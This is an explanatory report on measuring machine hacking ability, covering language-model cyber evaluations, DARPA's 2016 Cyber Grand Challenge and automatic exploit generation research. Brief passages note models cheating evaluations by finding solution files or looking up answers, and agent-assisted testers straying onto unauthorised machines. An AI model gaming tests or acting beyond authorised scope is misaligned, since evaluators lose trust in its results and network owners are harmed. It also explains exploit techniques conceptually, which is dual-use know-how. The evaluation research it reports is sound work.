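# How machine hacking ability has been measured, from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge to 2026

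## What is measured when a machine is tested for hacking

Tests of machine hacking ability measure how well a computer system finds flaws in software, uses them to break in and moves through a network, with little or no human help. Modern testing began in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a contest between fully automatic programs that it called cyber reasoning systems. Around the same time, academic researchers were comparing narrower tools for finding bugs. Since 2023, most tests have been of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The testers now include the companies that build the models, universities and government institutes in several countries. They often test a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing.

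The verdict that a system "can hack" can mean quite different things from one test to another. An invented example helps show the difference.

### A flaw in a badge printer

Suppose a museum prints name badges for its visitors. The badge program sets aside memory for 20 letters, copies in whatever the visitor types, and never checks the length. It works for years, until somebody types a name of 300 letters. The first 20 fill the space, the other 280 overwrite the memory beside it, and the program crashes.

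The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which amount to a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. The flaw is a zero-day until the maker of the badge program learns of it. After disclosure it becomes a known vulnerability, usually with a patch available, but a museum that never installs the patch stays exposed.

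A crash is only a nuisance, but the same flaw can be dangerous because the neighbouring memory often holds the address of the instruction the program should run next. A long name made of random letters overwrites that address with nonsense and stops the program, whereas a carefully built name could replace it with an address the attacker chose, and the program would continue from there under the attacker's control. The carefully built name is an exploit, meaning an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a security breach. Modern computers have protections against this, so gaining control can be far harder than causing a crash.

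The patch is one line of code that refuses any name longer than 20 letters. A patch that refused every name would be safe but useless to the museum, so a fair test of patching also checks that ordinary badges still print.

Tests have measured at least five abilities that appear in this story, and a system may do well at some and badly at others. Finding the flaw means noticing that the copying step lacks a check. Proving it means producing an input, here the 300-letter name, that makes the program visibly fail. A tool that only flags suspicious lines of code has not done this, and some of its warnings will be false. Exploiting the flaw means using it to gain control, and patching means removing it. The fifth ability, chaining, means combining weaknesses across more than one program. The badge computer holds nothing worth stealing, but it might store a password that also opens the ticket office's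 machine, which can reach the list of donors. To get the list, an attacker has to discover this route and get through each weakness along it.

### Tools, contests and simulated networks

A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software and records which ones make it crash. It would probably find the museum's flaw within moments. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, notes that fuzzing can check any security rule whose violation can be observed while the program runs, so a crash is only one possible sign. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) for comparing fuzzers, calls fuzzing "highly stochastic", meaning that its results depend heavily on chance. The same fuzzer can do well on a program in one run and badly in the next, which makes fuzzers hard to compare.

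Random inputs rarely reach code that runs only under unusual conditions. Suppose the badge program opens a hidden menu only when a number typed by the visitor, multiplied by 3 and increased by 7, equals 3,000,000,001. A fuzzer guessing among four billion numbers could take a very long time to find the right one. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, x, and follows the program's branches while collecting the conditions that x must meet on each path, as *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains. A solver then finds an input that meets them, here 999,999,998. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the similar example of a backdoor past a login check that only very particular inputs would open.

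A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a security competition in which solving a task yields a secret string, the flag, as proof. In some contests the organisers set separate tasks, each worth points. In attack-and-defence contests every team runs the same flawed services, which it must patch and keep working while it tries to steal flags from the other teams. DARPA's 2016 contest was an attack-and-defence contest. Tests of language models have mostly used separate tasks, because a few lines of code can check a flag without anyone having to judge the answer.

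A cyber range is a simulated network built to be attacked. It tests whether an attacker can link many steps to reach a goal.

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a system, it has to work as an agent, which means it uses tools to run commands in a loop and reads each result before taking the next step. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. A hacking test measures the model and the scaffold together, so the same model can score differently in another scaffold.

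### The parts of a test

A joint exercise by government bodies shows the parts of a test unusually clearly because it was meant mainly to study the testing method, not the models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers from the UK, Australia and the EU gave CTF challenges to two unnamed open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or modify. Forty of the challenges were at professional level and 79 were much easier. Each agent had a command line and a tool for running Python programs, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a token being the fragment of text in which a language model reads and writes. The testers ran ten attempts at each task, scored each attempt as a success or a failure, and compared the two models.

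Each of those choices can affect the result, sometimes in unexpected ways. Removing the Python tool had no significant effect on success in the testers' statistical analysis. The agents ran Python from the command line instead, although one of them used 120 times as many tokens on the easier tasks.

Disabling a model's safeguards is also a form of help. Developers use refusal training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a model from assisting with attacks. Testers who want to know what the model could do without these safeguards often turn them off. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to record whether safeguards were on or off and why. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU.

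Studies differ on how much a larger token budget helps. In the joint exercise, one model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder tasks, yet doubling its budget gained it almost nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, gave ten leading models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving when they hit the limit (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that stronger models are better at using extra tokens to solve tasks. If so, a small fixed budget understates the ability of the best models most, and those are the models that people worry about. Testers can also limit time or steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives an agent 150 steps to break into a website and 500 to move on through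 the internal network, with two hours for each.

Testers also choose how many guesses at the flag an agent gets within one attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) allows three. In the British institute's CTF runs, the model learned whether it had succeeded, which kept it from stopping too early on a wrong answer.

Scoring by flag is unambiguous, but a flag doesn't show how the system obtained it. The International Network's guide warns of models that looked up answers online or found solution files left in the test environment. Ranges allow partial credit; McFadyen and colleagues used one with 32 milestones. Open-ended work has no flag, so experts have to decide what counts as a finding and how serious it is.

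A score of 30 per cent means very little without a comparison. Testers have compared machines with other machines, existing tools and people. Some now express results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Comparisons between machines are no longer useful at saturation, when the best systems all score too high for the test to distinguish them.

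There is no settled standard for measuring machine hacking ability. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened a draft guide for comment in January 2026, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### One success in ten

Allowing more attempts can turn a poor score into an excellent one. If a system has a chance p of solving a task on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Researchers call this measure pass@10.

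| Chance on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

An average over attempts can hide differences in how reliably systems solve each task. If system A solves two of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the other eight, while system B has a 20 per cent chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt, both average 20 per cent. Under pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, A still scores 20 per cent, but B scores about 89 per cent on average.

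Real agents behave much like B on some tasks. Of the 79 easier challenges in the joint exercise, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Seah and colleagues suggest that pass@10 may suit cases where a single success is enough, such as an attacker who can retry without consequence. The single-attempt rate is a better measure for an attacker whose failures set off alarms or crash the target.

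McFadyen and colleagues report reach and reliability separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both measures on the CTF tasks. Other testers publish a single figure, but they calculate it in different ways. *Beyond Success Rate* averages three runs, whereas *AgentCyberRange* reports pass@3, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

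### Capability, uplift and risk

Everything so far concerns capability, what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Tests measure only performance, so a failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing, since it may come from a refusal, a small budget or a poorly designed scaffold. A success achieved without cheating is much stronger evidence that the ability is there, but a system that succeeds once in twenty tries is hardly reliable, whatever its pass@10.

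Some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a system's help than with the tools they already had. These tests need human participants. In a randomised trial that the British institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND, half of 157 participants were given access to leading 2025 models (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). On the easiest of three attack chains, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically skilled participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so the trial measured uplift from models with their safeguards on.

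A few months later RAND gave the same challenges to agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The models were newer, and they now ran commands themselves instead of only giving advice in a chat window. Comparing the two studies does not reveal how much each change contributed. It does show that an uplift result can go out of date within months, since anyone able to install the agent now had the help that the chatbots had mostly failed to provide.

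Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission) into 20 pairs and gave one person in each pair a language-model agent for eight hours. Those with the agent made more valid findings and got further into the network, though the highest individual score went to somebody working without it. They also strayed more often onto machines they had no permission to touch. In its one run alone, the same agent never gained a foothold on any internal machine. A single run is limited evidence, given the arithmetic above, but the result suggests that a system that fails alone can still help a person a good deal.

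NIST defines risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its effects would be, as quoted by ND-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for the US defence industry. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability scores cover only part of the likelihood, which also depends on whether attackers find a tool cheaper, easier or harder to detect than what they already use. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. Language models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that spring, when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Writing the emails was probably never the main limit on phishing. The example is now old, and it concerns text, which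 attackers could always write themselves, whereas an agent that carries out the attack removes more of the work.

Defenders affect both terms, but Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of offence alone leave them out, along with any help AI gives them. Some researchers have tried to complete the calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of AI-assisted attack and describes its results as illustrative. For a scenario of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) against smaller businesses, human experts gave far higher estimates of the added risk than language models standing in for experts did, in places more than ten times higher, even though both sets of estimates were based on the same assumed level of AI capability.

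## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 to test whether machines could find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Security experts did this work largely by hand, and DARPA (2016) cited estimates that a flaw lasted 10 months on average before anyone found and patched it. The agency had earlier used a prize contest to speed up work on self-driving cars. For this contest, it offered $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third.

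More than 100 teams entered, and a qualifier in 2015 cut them to seven. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, explain in *House Rules* that each team's system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs that nobody on the team had seen. The programs came as binaries, which are compiled machine code without the human-readable source, and their writers had planted vulnerabilities in them. For each program, a system had to return a patched version and an input that crashed the original. A patch that blocked none of the writers' own exploits scored zero, so crashing programs was not enough to qualify.

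One of the seven finalists was Shellphish, a group of hackers from a security laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group built its qualifying entry in two and a half weeks, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). The entry crashed 42 of the programs and protected 49 from crashing. One of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed too poorly.

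### An operating system with seven calls

All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as open a file or send data. DECREE had no files and only seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. The seven calls let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, free memory and get random numbers.

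DECREE's seven system calls mattered because almost every contestant used symbolic execution, which requires someone to write a model of each system call the analyzed program makes. Seven models are quick to write, but writing more than 300 is long, tedious work that teaches little about finding flaws. Team Shellphish (2017) reported in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members considered DECREE the main thing that made the contest possible "with humanity's current level of technology".

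The programs were also convenient because they needed no outside libraries and most were small compared with a web browser or word processor. Their developers had compiled nearly all of them without the optimisations that make machine code hard to analyse. The processor, however, was an ordinary type.

### The final

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, in front of about 5,000 people. It ran for 96 rounds over nine hours and 12 minutes, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and cut the machines off from any outside network. The teams watched from near the stage and could not touch their systems, even to restart them.

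Over the day, DARPA used 82 challenge sets, usually 15 at a time. Each set (called a program from here on) was a network service made up of one or more executables, and every system had to run its own copy. In each round, a system could submit a patch for its copy, exploits against its rivals' copies, and filters to block hostile traffic. The organisers' computers ran the exploits and installed the patches, so no system attacked another directly.

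An exploit now had to do more than crash a program. One way to prove it was to crash the program while two of the processor's registers held values agreed beforehand with the referee, which represented taking control of a machine. The other was to read four bytes from a page of secret data, which represented theft. Systems could also download their rivals' patched programs and look for flaws that the patches had missed or introduced.

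For each program in each round, a system earned:

availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program's functions or made it slower or larger. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the system's copy in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six opponents the system exploited. If a system's copy worked perfectly, no rival exploited it, and the system exploited two of the six opponents, Evaluation was 1 + 2/6, or 1.33. The system then earned 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100, or about 267 points. Exploiting all six opponents would have earned it 400, the maximum.

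One of the programs, written by Dustin Fraze, simulated a small gambling parlour. Its dice game stored the rolls in a fixed amount of memory, and a player who chose more than 16 rounds overflowed it, as the long name did in the museum's badge program. The crash was deliberately hard to exploit, because the numbers that overflowed came from a random number generator and not directly from the attacker. Two systems attacked the program from round 53 onwards and failed every time. In round 58 Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, succeeded against four opponents at once, which was worth up to 333 points. Two of the four soon had defences that stopped the exploit. It still worked against the other two, Mayhem and Jima, when the program was removed from the game after round 66.

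### The price of a patch

In each round, a system that did nothing earned 200 points for every program that no rival exploited and 100 for every program that a rival did. A system that patched a program scored zero on it for one round while rivals inspected the new version. If nobody was going to attack the program, the system lost 200 points that it could not win back. If an attack was already succeeding, the system lost only 100 points in that round and gained 100 in every later round in which the patch held, so it was ahead by the second such round. A patch made before any attack had to block attacks in two later rounds just to make up for the 200 points lost.

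The best strategy therefore depended on how many programs the rivals would exploit, which nobody knew beforehand. Shellphish guessed about 70 per cent, roughly the share of programs that systems had crashed in the qualifier, and set Mechanical Phish to patch every program once. The seven systems exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the stricter standard of proof, which was a working exploit rather than a crash. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working exploits for only 15. Shellphish attributes some of that shortfall to bugs in the system, one of which made it skip every challenge set with more than one program.

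Even without the bugs, the step from crash to exploit was hard. Mechanical Phish recognised a short list of crash types and tried a few prepared techniques on each. Human attackers often steer a program into a helpful state before triggering a flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not do this. Another contest author, Joe Rogers, built a program with a flaw in its heap, the memory a program allocates in pieces as it runs. Rogers rated the flaw easy to find and fix but hard to prove, because triggering it also corrupted the records the program needed to keep running.

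### The results

The figures below come from Team Shellphish's analysis of the contest data. A flag here is one successful exploit against one opponent in one round.

| System (team) | Final score | Programs it exploited | Flags captured | Programs on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
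| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs, captured the most flags and had the fewest of its own programs exploited, but its patching strategy kept it from winning and it finished third. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs but had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. By Team Shellphish's count, it lost about 17,000 points in rounds scored as zero after patching, slightly more than the gap to first place.

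Team Shellphish recalculated Mechanical Phish's score under other strategies. If the system had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched a program only after launching its own exploit against that program, on the assumption that rivals would soon have an exploit too, it would have scored 271,506 and won. The team calls these calculations fantasy, since every contestant could revise its choices in hindsight, and Mayhem had more to gain from doing so than most.

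Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University who had spent years working on programs that write exploits. Its co-founder David Brumley describes the system in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). Fuzzing found 67 per cent of its bugs and symbolic execution 33 per cent, but the two methods depended on each other more than that split suggests. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. Before using a patch, Mayhem tested whether it slowed the program or broke any of its functions. A patch that slowed a program by more than 5 per cent might be worse than leaving the flaw in place, unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Mayhem patched only 10 programs.

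Mayhem won even though it stopped working partway through. Team Shellphish found that it captured its last flag in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. A security specialist who blogs as fuzyll (2016) wrote that Mayhem was idle for about the last 30 rounds and attributed this to it taking too long to receive data. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that Mayhem had led for most of the day.

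The failure did so little harm because a system could score well by doing nothing. According to fuzyll's round-by-round table, Mayhem scored 11,927 points more than an idle system would have in the first 38 rounds, and 385 points fewer in the other 58.

### Third place for doing nothing

Fuzyll made the table to see how an entrant that did nothing would have finished. He gave this imaginary entrant 200 points per program per round, or 100 if an exploit for that program had worked against any contestant in that round. The total was 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish repeated the calculation with a harsher rule. Once an exploit had worked against any contestant, the program also counted as exploited in every later round. The imaginary entrant scored 255,678, still more than Mechanical Phish.

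Both calculations could overstate how well the imaginary team would have done. Fuzyll accepted the organisers' scoring of each round without verifying it, and pointed out that some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched. Those exploits would have worked against a team that never patched, but they were not recorded as successes. Team Shellphish raised the similar possibility that teams had held back exploits when all their opponents had patches, but doubted that this happened often, given how few programs Mayhem had patched. The imaginary team would also have failed to qualify for the final in Las Vegas with the same strategy, because returning the original programs in the qualifier earned zero.

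Fuzyll called the scoring design "solid", although the result seems to reflect badly on it. In Fuzyll's view, the organisers wanted systems that understood a flaw well enough to both prove and fix it, and they rewarded systems that did both. Doing nothing came third because the problem was very hard and every system was incomplete.

Fuzyll's totals give this reply some support. They imply that a successful exploit existed in 259 of 1,422 cases, or 18 per cent, counting each program once for every round it was in play. The imaginary system therefore lost 25,900 points to exploits. It would have lost only 16,400 by patching all 82 programs, if every patch had been flawless and in place before the first exploit arrived. It would then have scored about 268,000 without attacking anyone, more than every real system except Mayhem. The real patches often arrived too late, broke something, slowed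 the program down or failed to stop the exploit.

But the design was partly to blame. Every program had a planted flaw, and for the 62 that nobody exploited, vulnerable and repaired copies earned the same 200 points a round. Even a perfect patch to one of those programs could only lose points. The qualifier had avoided this by running the program authors' exploits against every patch. The organisers dropped that check from the final because those exploits were unlikely to work once systems had begun altering their copies. Price and colleagues accept that keeping it might have given teams more reason to patch and better shown what their systems could do. Without it, the security score depended on what six rivals could break, and is a poor measure of how many flaws the patches removed.

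### Noise and side effects

Small errors in measuring availability may also have affected the ranking. A patch could not take effect before a program's third round, so in its first round all seven teams were running identical copies and should have received identical scores. Team Shellphish found that first-round availability instead averaged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for the unluckiest, Shellphish itself. If those two had swapped luck throughout the contest, the gap between them would have changed by about 3.2 per cent. This estimate assumes that the first-round error persisted in later rounds, which Team Shellphish does not show. Only 2.9 per cent separated second place from third, and the next three gaps were smaller. Mayhem's lead was safe, but the teams behind it could have finished in a quite different order.

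A second problem began in round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched one program. In the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed, and it responded by withdrawing every patch. Over rounds 40 to 42 it earned about 4,900 fewer points than a system that did nothing would have. Team Shellphish calls this "cross-talk" in the scoring and says it affected two other teams. Price and colleagues describe what may be the same incident, at a team they do not name, and call it self-inflicted. All of a team's programs ran on one shared machine, and in their account one program used so much processor time that it slowed the rest. If this is what happened to Shellphish, the measurements were correct and Mechanical Phish misinterpreted them.

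The organisers worked hard to make scores repeatable, including by fixing the seed for every random number, but they regretted measuring elapsed time, which varies with small delays in the network and the operating system. They had included it to capture the delay caused by traffic filters, but most teams then avoided filters because they could not predict the penalty. One team wrote exploits that stole the secret data and then trapped the victim's program in an endless loop, which could lower the scores of everything else on the same machine.

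Teams found other ways to game the scoring instead of fixing flaws. DARPA wanted targeted repairs, so it penalised patches that used extra memory or processor time, as general-purpose hardening tends to do. Because many of the programs were tiny, it padded each one with a document and a pointless calculation to leave some slack for patches. Several teams discovered the padding in practice sessions, removed it and used the freed memory and processor time for general-purpose hardening. One team added a decoy flaw to most of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted exploits on it.

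### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem became the first machine to play in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention held alongside DARPA's event. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any finish except last "would be shocking".

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. LegitBS (2016), the group that organised the contest, published final scores of 113,555 for the winners, 73,368 for the team in fourteenth place and 72,047 for Mayhem. The organisers had corrected these scores after discovering that their software failed to re-run exploits in later rounds. LegitBS also reported that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during play, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

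The margin makes Mayhem look stronger than it was, because LegitBS had built that year's contest in the same format as DARPA's, which Mayhem was designed for and the human teams were not used to. Mayhem's score, 63 per cent of the winners' total, may also be less impressive than it sounds if the scoring rewarded inactivity as generously as DARPA's had. Still, the result puts Mayhem within reach of teams that had qualified for one of the hardest hacking contests in the world. Brumley was also faculty mentor to the winning team, so he could compare the two sides closely. He writes that at one point his human players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. But Mayhem could find only the kinds of flaw that its builders had programmed it to look for.

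Shellphish had qualified for both contests, so its players brought Mechanical Phish along to help. The system recorded how people interacted with a program and started its own search from those interactions, which often took it deep into code it could not have reached alone. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish working from human input. The team finished tenth. These results were an early sign that a system could be more useful working with people than its solo results suggested, although nobody measured how the same players would have done without it.

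### Outside DECREE

Walker called the final a "clear proof of principle" for automated cyber defence and compared it to the Wright brothers' short first flight. The final did show that the systems could operate autonomously. Seven of them spent nine hours finding flaws in unfamiliar binaries, exploiting some of them and issuing patches, and nobody could step in, even when the eventual winner stalled. There was weaker evidence that the systems could defend software. Passive copies of most programs were never in danger, and the systems' patches were about as likely to lose points as to save them.

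The final also did not test chaining, the ability to move from one compromised machine to the next. Each program was independent, and an exploit ended once it captured a flag.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contestants to the first self-driving cars, which raced in a desert and would have performed badly in a city. After the contest, Mechanical Phish could analyse and patch Linux programs, but only those that used very few system calls. Its method of rewriting binaries was also unlikely to work well on large programs, because telling code from data gets harder as a program grows.

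DARPA released the programs and the contest data, and Shellphish published its whole system. Researchers have since used this material to test newer tools, as Yun, Kapil and Kim did in *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (2019). DARPA's second contest, which ended in 2025, dropped the purpose-built operating system and had machines find and repair flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java (*SoK*, 2026).

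## Programs that write exploits, 2008 to 2020

Mayhem's win in 2016 grew out of academic research on automatic exploit generation, which had been producing results for about eight years. The stated purpose of this research was defensive. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later overview by the group behind Mayhem, gives the aim as identifying security-critical bugs so that developers can fix them first. A developer with a long list of crashes can't easily tell which of them an attacker could use, and a working exploit proves that an attacker could use at least one.

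### An attack written as a condition

Symbolic execution can find an input that reaches a chosen point in a program, but an exploit has to do more than get there. For the museum's badge printer, the solver would need a name that both overflows its space and replaces the stored address with that of the attacker's code, which must already be in memory. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, combined these requirements in a formula, given here in simpler notation:

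bug(x) ∧ exploit(x) = true

The unknown x is the input, and ∧ means "and". The first condition holds if the program breaks a safety rule, for instance by writing outside the memory it set aside. The second holds if the attacker then gains control. A solver looks for an x that satisfies both, and any x it finds is an exploit. If no such x exists, the flaw may still be exploitable, because the formula describes only one path through the program and one kind of attack.

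Engineers normally use these tools to prove that a program can never reach a bad state, while programs that write exploits use them to find an input that causes one.

### Exploits from patches

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) described an early way to generate exploits from patches. They noted that many patches simply add a missing check on the input. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it, so an input that fails the check will probably exploit the unpatched program.

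The paper's running example is a program that takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps round to near zero, and the program reserves far too little memory. The patch adds a check that the result is larger than the original number. Only three of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fail that check, but a solver can calculate one from the check.

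The method produced exploits for all five Microsoft programs the researchers tried, including three for which they knew of no public exploit. An existing tool took between 17 seconds and about six minutes to list the differences between the old and new versions. The fastest technique that worked then took between 6 and 104 seconds to generate an exploit. No single technique worked on all five programs. Following one recorded run of the program worked on three, analysing many paths at once worked on two, and combining these techniques worked on four.

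The researchers defined an exploit broadly, as any input that breaks a stated safety rule. At first, three of the five inputs only crashed a program, one froze the whole computer and one exposed protected files. The researchers later turned the three crashes into control of the program, but they had to relaunch each attack until the program's memory happened to have the layout the exploit needed. They also left out patches that fix a flaw without adding a check, such as one that enlarges the space for the input.

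Even so, the result mattered for how companies distribute patches. Brumley and colleagues cited measurements showing that it took about a day for 80 per cent of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Somebody who received the patch early could have an exploit within minutes and attack machines that had not yet downloaded the patch. One remedy they proposed was to send out encrypted patches and then release a short key to everyone at once.

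### From source code to compiled programs

Sean Heelan's 2009 master's thesis at Oxford presented a method for turning an input that crashes a program into an exploit. The method collected the conditions along the crashing path, added a description of a successful exploit and gave the combined formula to a solver. Heelan later judged, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, that this approach worked against software with few protections, such as poorly made internet-connected devices, but was not a reasonable way to exploit real-world software in general.

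AEG, the 2011 system, searched a program's source code for a flaw instead of starting from a crash. It then ran the compiled program to measure where everything lay in memory, which the source code does not reveal. It used these measurements to build the formula, then solved it to produce an exploit. It ran the exploit to check that it opened a shell, a command line from which an attacker can control the machine.

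Programs contain loops, so the number of possible paths can be infinite. AEG narrowed the search by ignoring inputs that were unlikely to lead to an exploit, such as those too short to overflow anything. An existing symbolic execution tool, KLEE, found only one of the flaws that AEG exploited.

AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes on average. Ten of the 16 needed no hints from the user. For five more, the user had to supply part of the input, such as the "@" that one mail program expected in an address, and the last needed an almost complete example of the input. Avgerinos and colleagues had picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, but two of the exploits used previously unknown vulnerabilities.

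"AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation" concluded that it was wrong to think untrained attackers would find it hard to create zero-day exploits. The evidence for this was thin. Of the 16 exploits, 14 required the attacker to be able to run programs on the machine already, including both zero-days. AEG also did not try to defeat two common protections. One, address randomisation, moves a program's memory around each time it starts, so an address measured in one run is wrong in the next. The other stops the processor from running data as code. The table of results lists only successes, so it gives no success rate.

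Mayhem, first described in 2012, removed the need for source code by working directly on compiled programs. This made it a much better fit for the 2016 contest, where the systems received only binaries. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation*, a systematic review by Bui, Iannone and colleagues (2025), lists an evaluation on 22 Linux programs and seven Windows programs that matches Mayhem.

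### Why the heap was harder

Most of this work dealt with the stack, the part of memory that holds each running function's variables and the address to return to when the function finishes. The path a program takes largely determines the stack's layout, so a tool can use that path to calculate what an overflow will overwrite.

Heap memory, which a program requests piece by piece, has no such fixed neighbours. Suppose the badge program requested a piece for each visitor who arrived and gave it back when the visitor left. An overlong name would spill into the next piece, and what was there would depend on who had arrived and left before. An attacker would need something valuable there, such as a stored address. But the attacker cannot tell the allocator, the code that hands out the pieces, where to put anything, and can only influence the layout by making visitors come and go.

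In *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018), Heelan, Melham and Kroening explain why solvers were little help. Many allocators have thousands of lines of code, with complex data structures and unbounded loops that symbolic execution handles badly. A formal model of one allocator would take a lot of work to build and might not apply to the allocator's next version. The researchers also write that none of the systems in DARPA's 2016 contest seemed to address the heap specifically.

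Heelan and colleagues used random search instead of trying to solve the problem directly. Their program generated random sequences of memory requests and releases, ran each one, and measured the distance between the two pieces of memory that had to be neighbours. Many sequences produce the same arrangement, so this method is more likely to work than it might seem. The two pieces can be anywhere in memory as long as they are side by side, and the order of the earlier steps often doesn't matter.

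With up to 500,000 guesses per problem, the search solved 100, 99 and 72 per cent of artificial problems on three widely used allocators when the program made no unwanted memory requests. The allocator with the lowest score keeps pieces of memory of different sizes apart, which leaves fewer ways to place two of them next to each other. When the program made several unwanted requests around the important ones, the rates fell to between 33 and 41 per cent.

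The researchers then built Shrike, a system that applied the search to the interpreter for PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. They paired three known vulnerabilities with ten structures worth corrupting to make 30 problems, and allowed 12 hours for each. Shrike solved 21 problems, including all 15 without unwanted requests and six of the 15 with them. It solved these in less than ten minutes on average.

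These 21 successes were memory layouts, not exploits. The researchers did produce a complete exploit for a fourth vulnerability, but a person designed it and marked where the memory had to be arranged. Shrike filled in that step in under ten seconds. The method also assumed that the allocator was deterministic and that the attacker knew the heap's starting state. That is often realistic for an attacker who can already run code on the machine, but much less so for an attack over a network.

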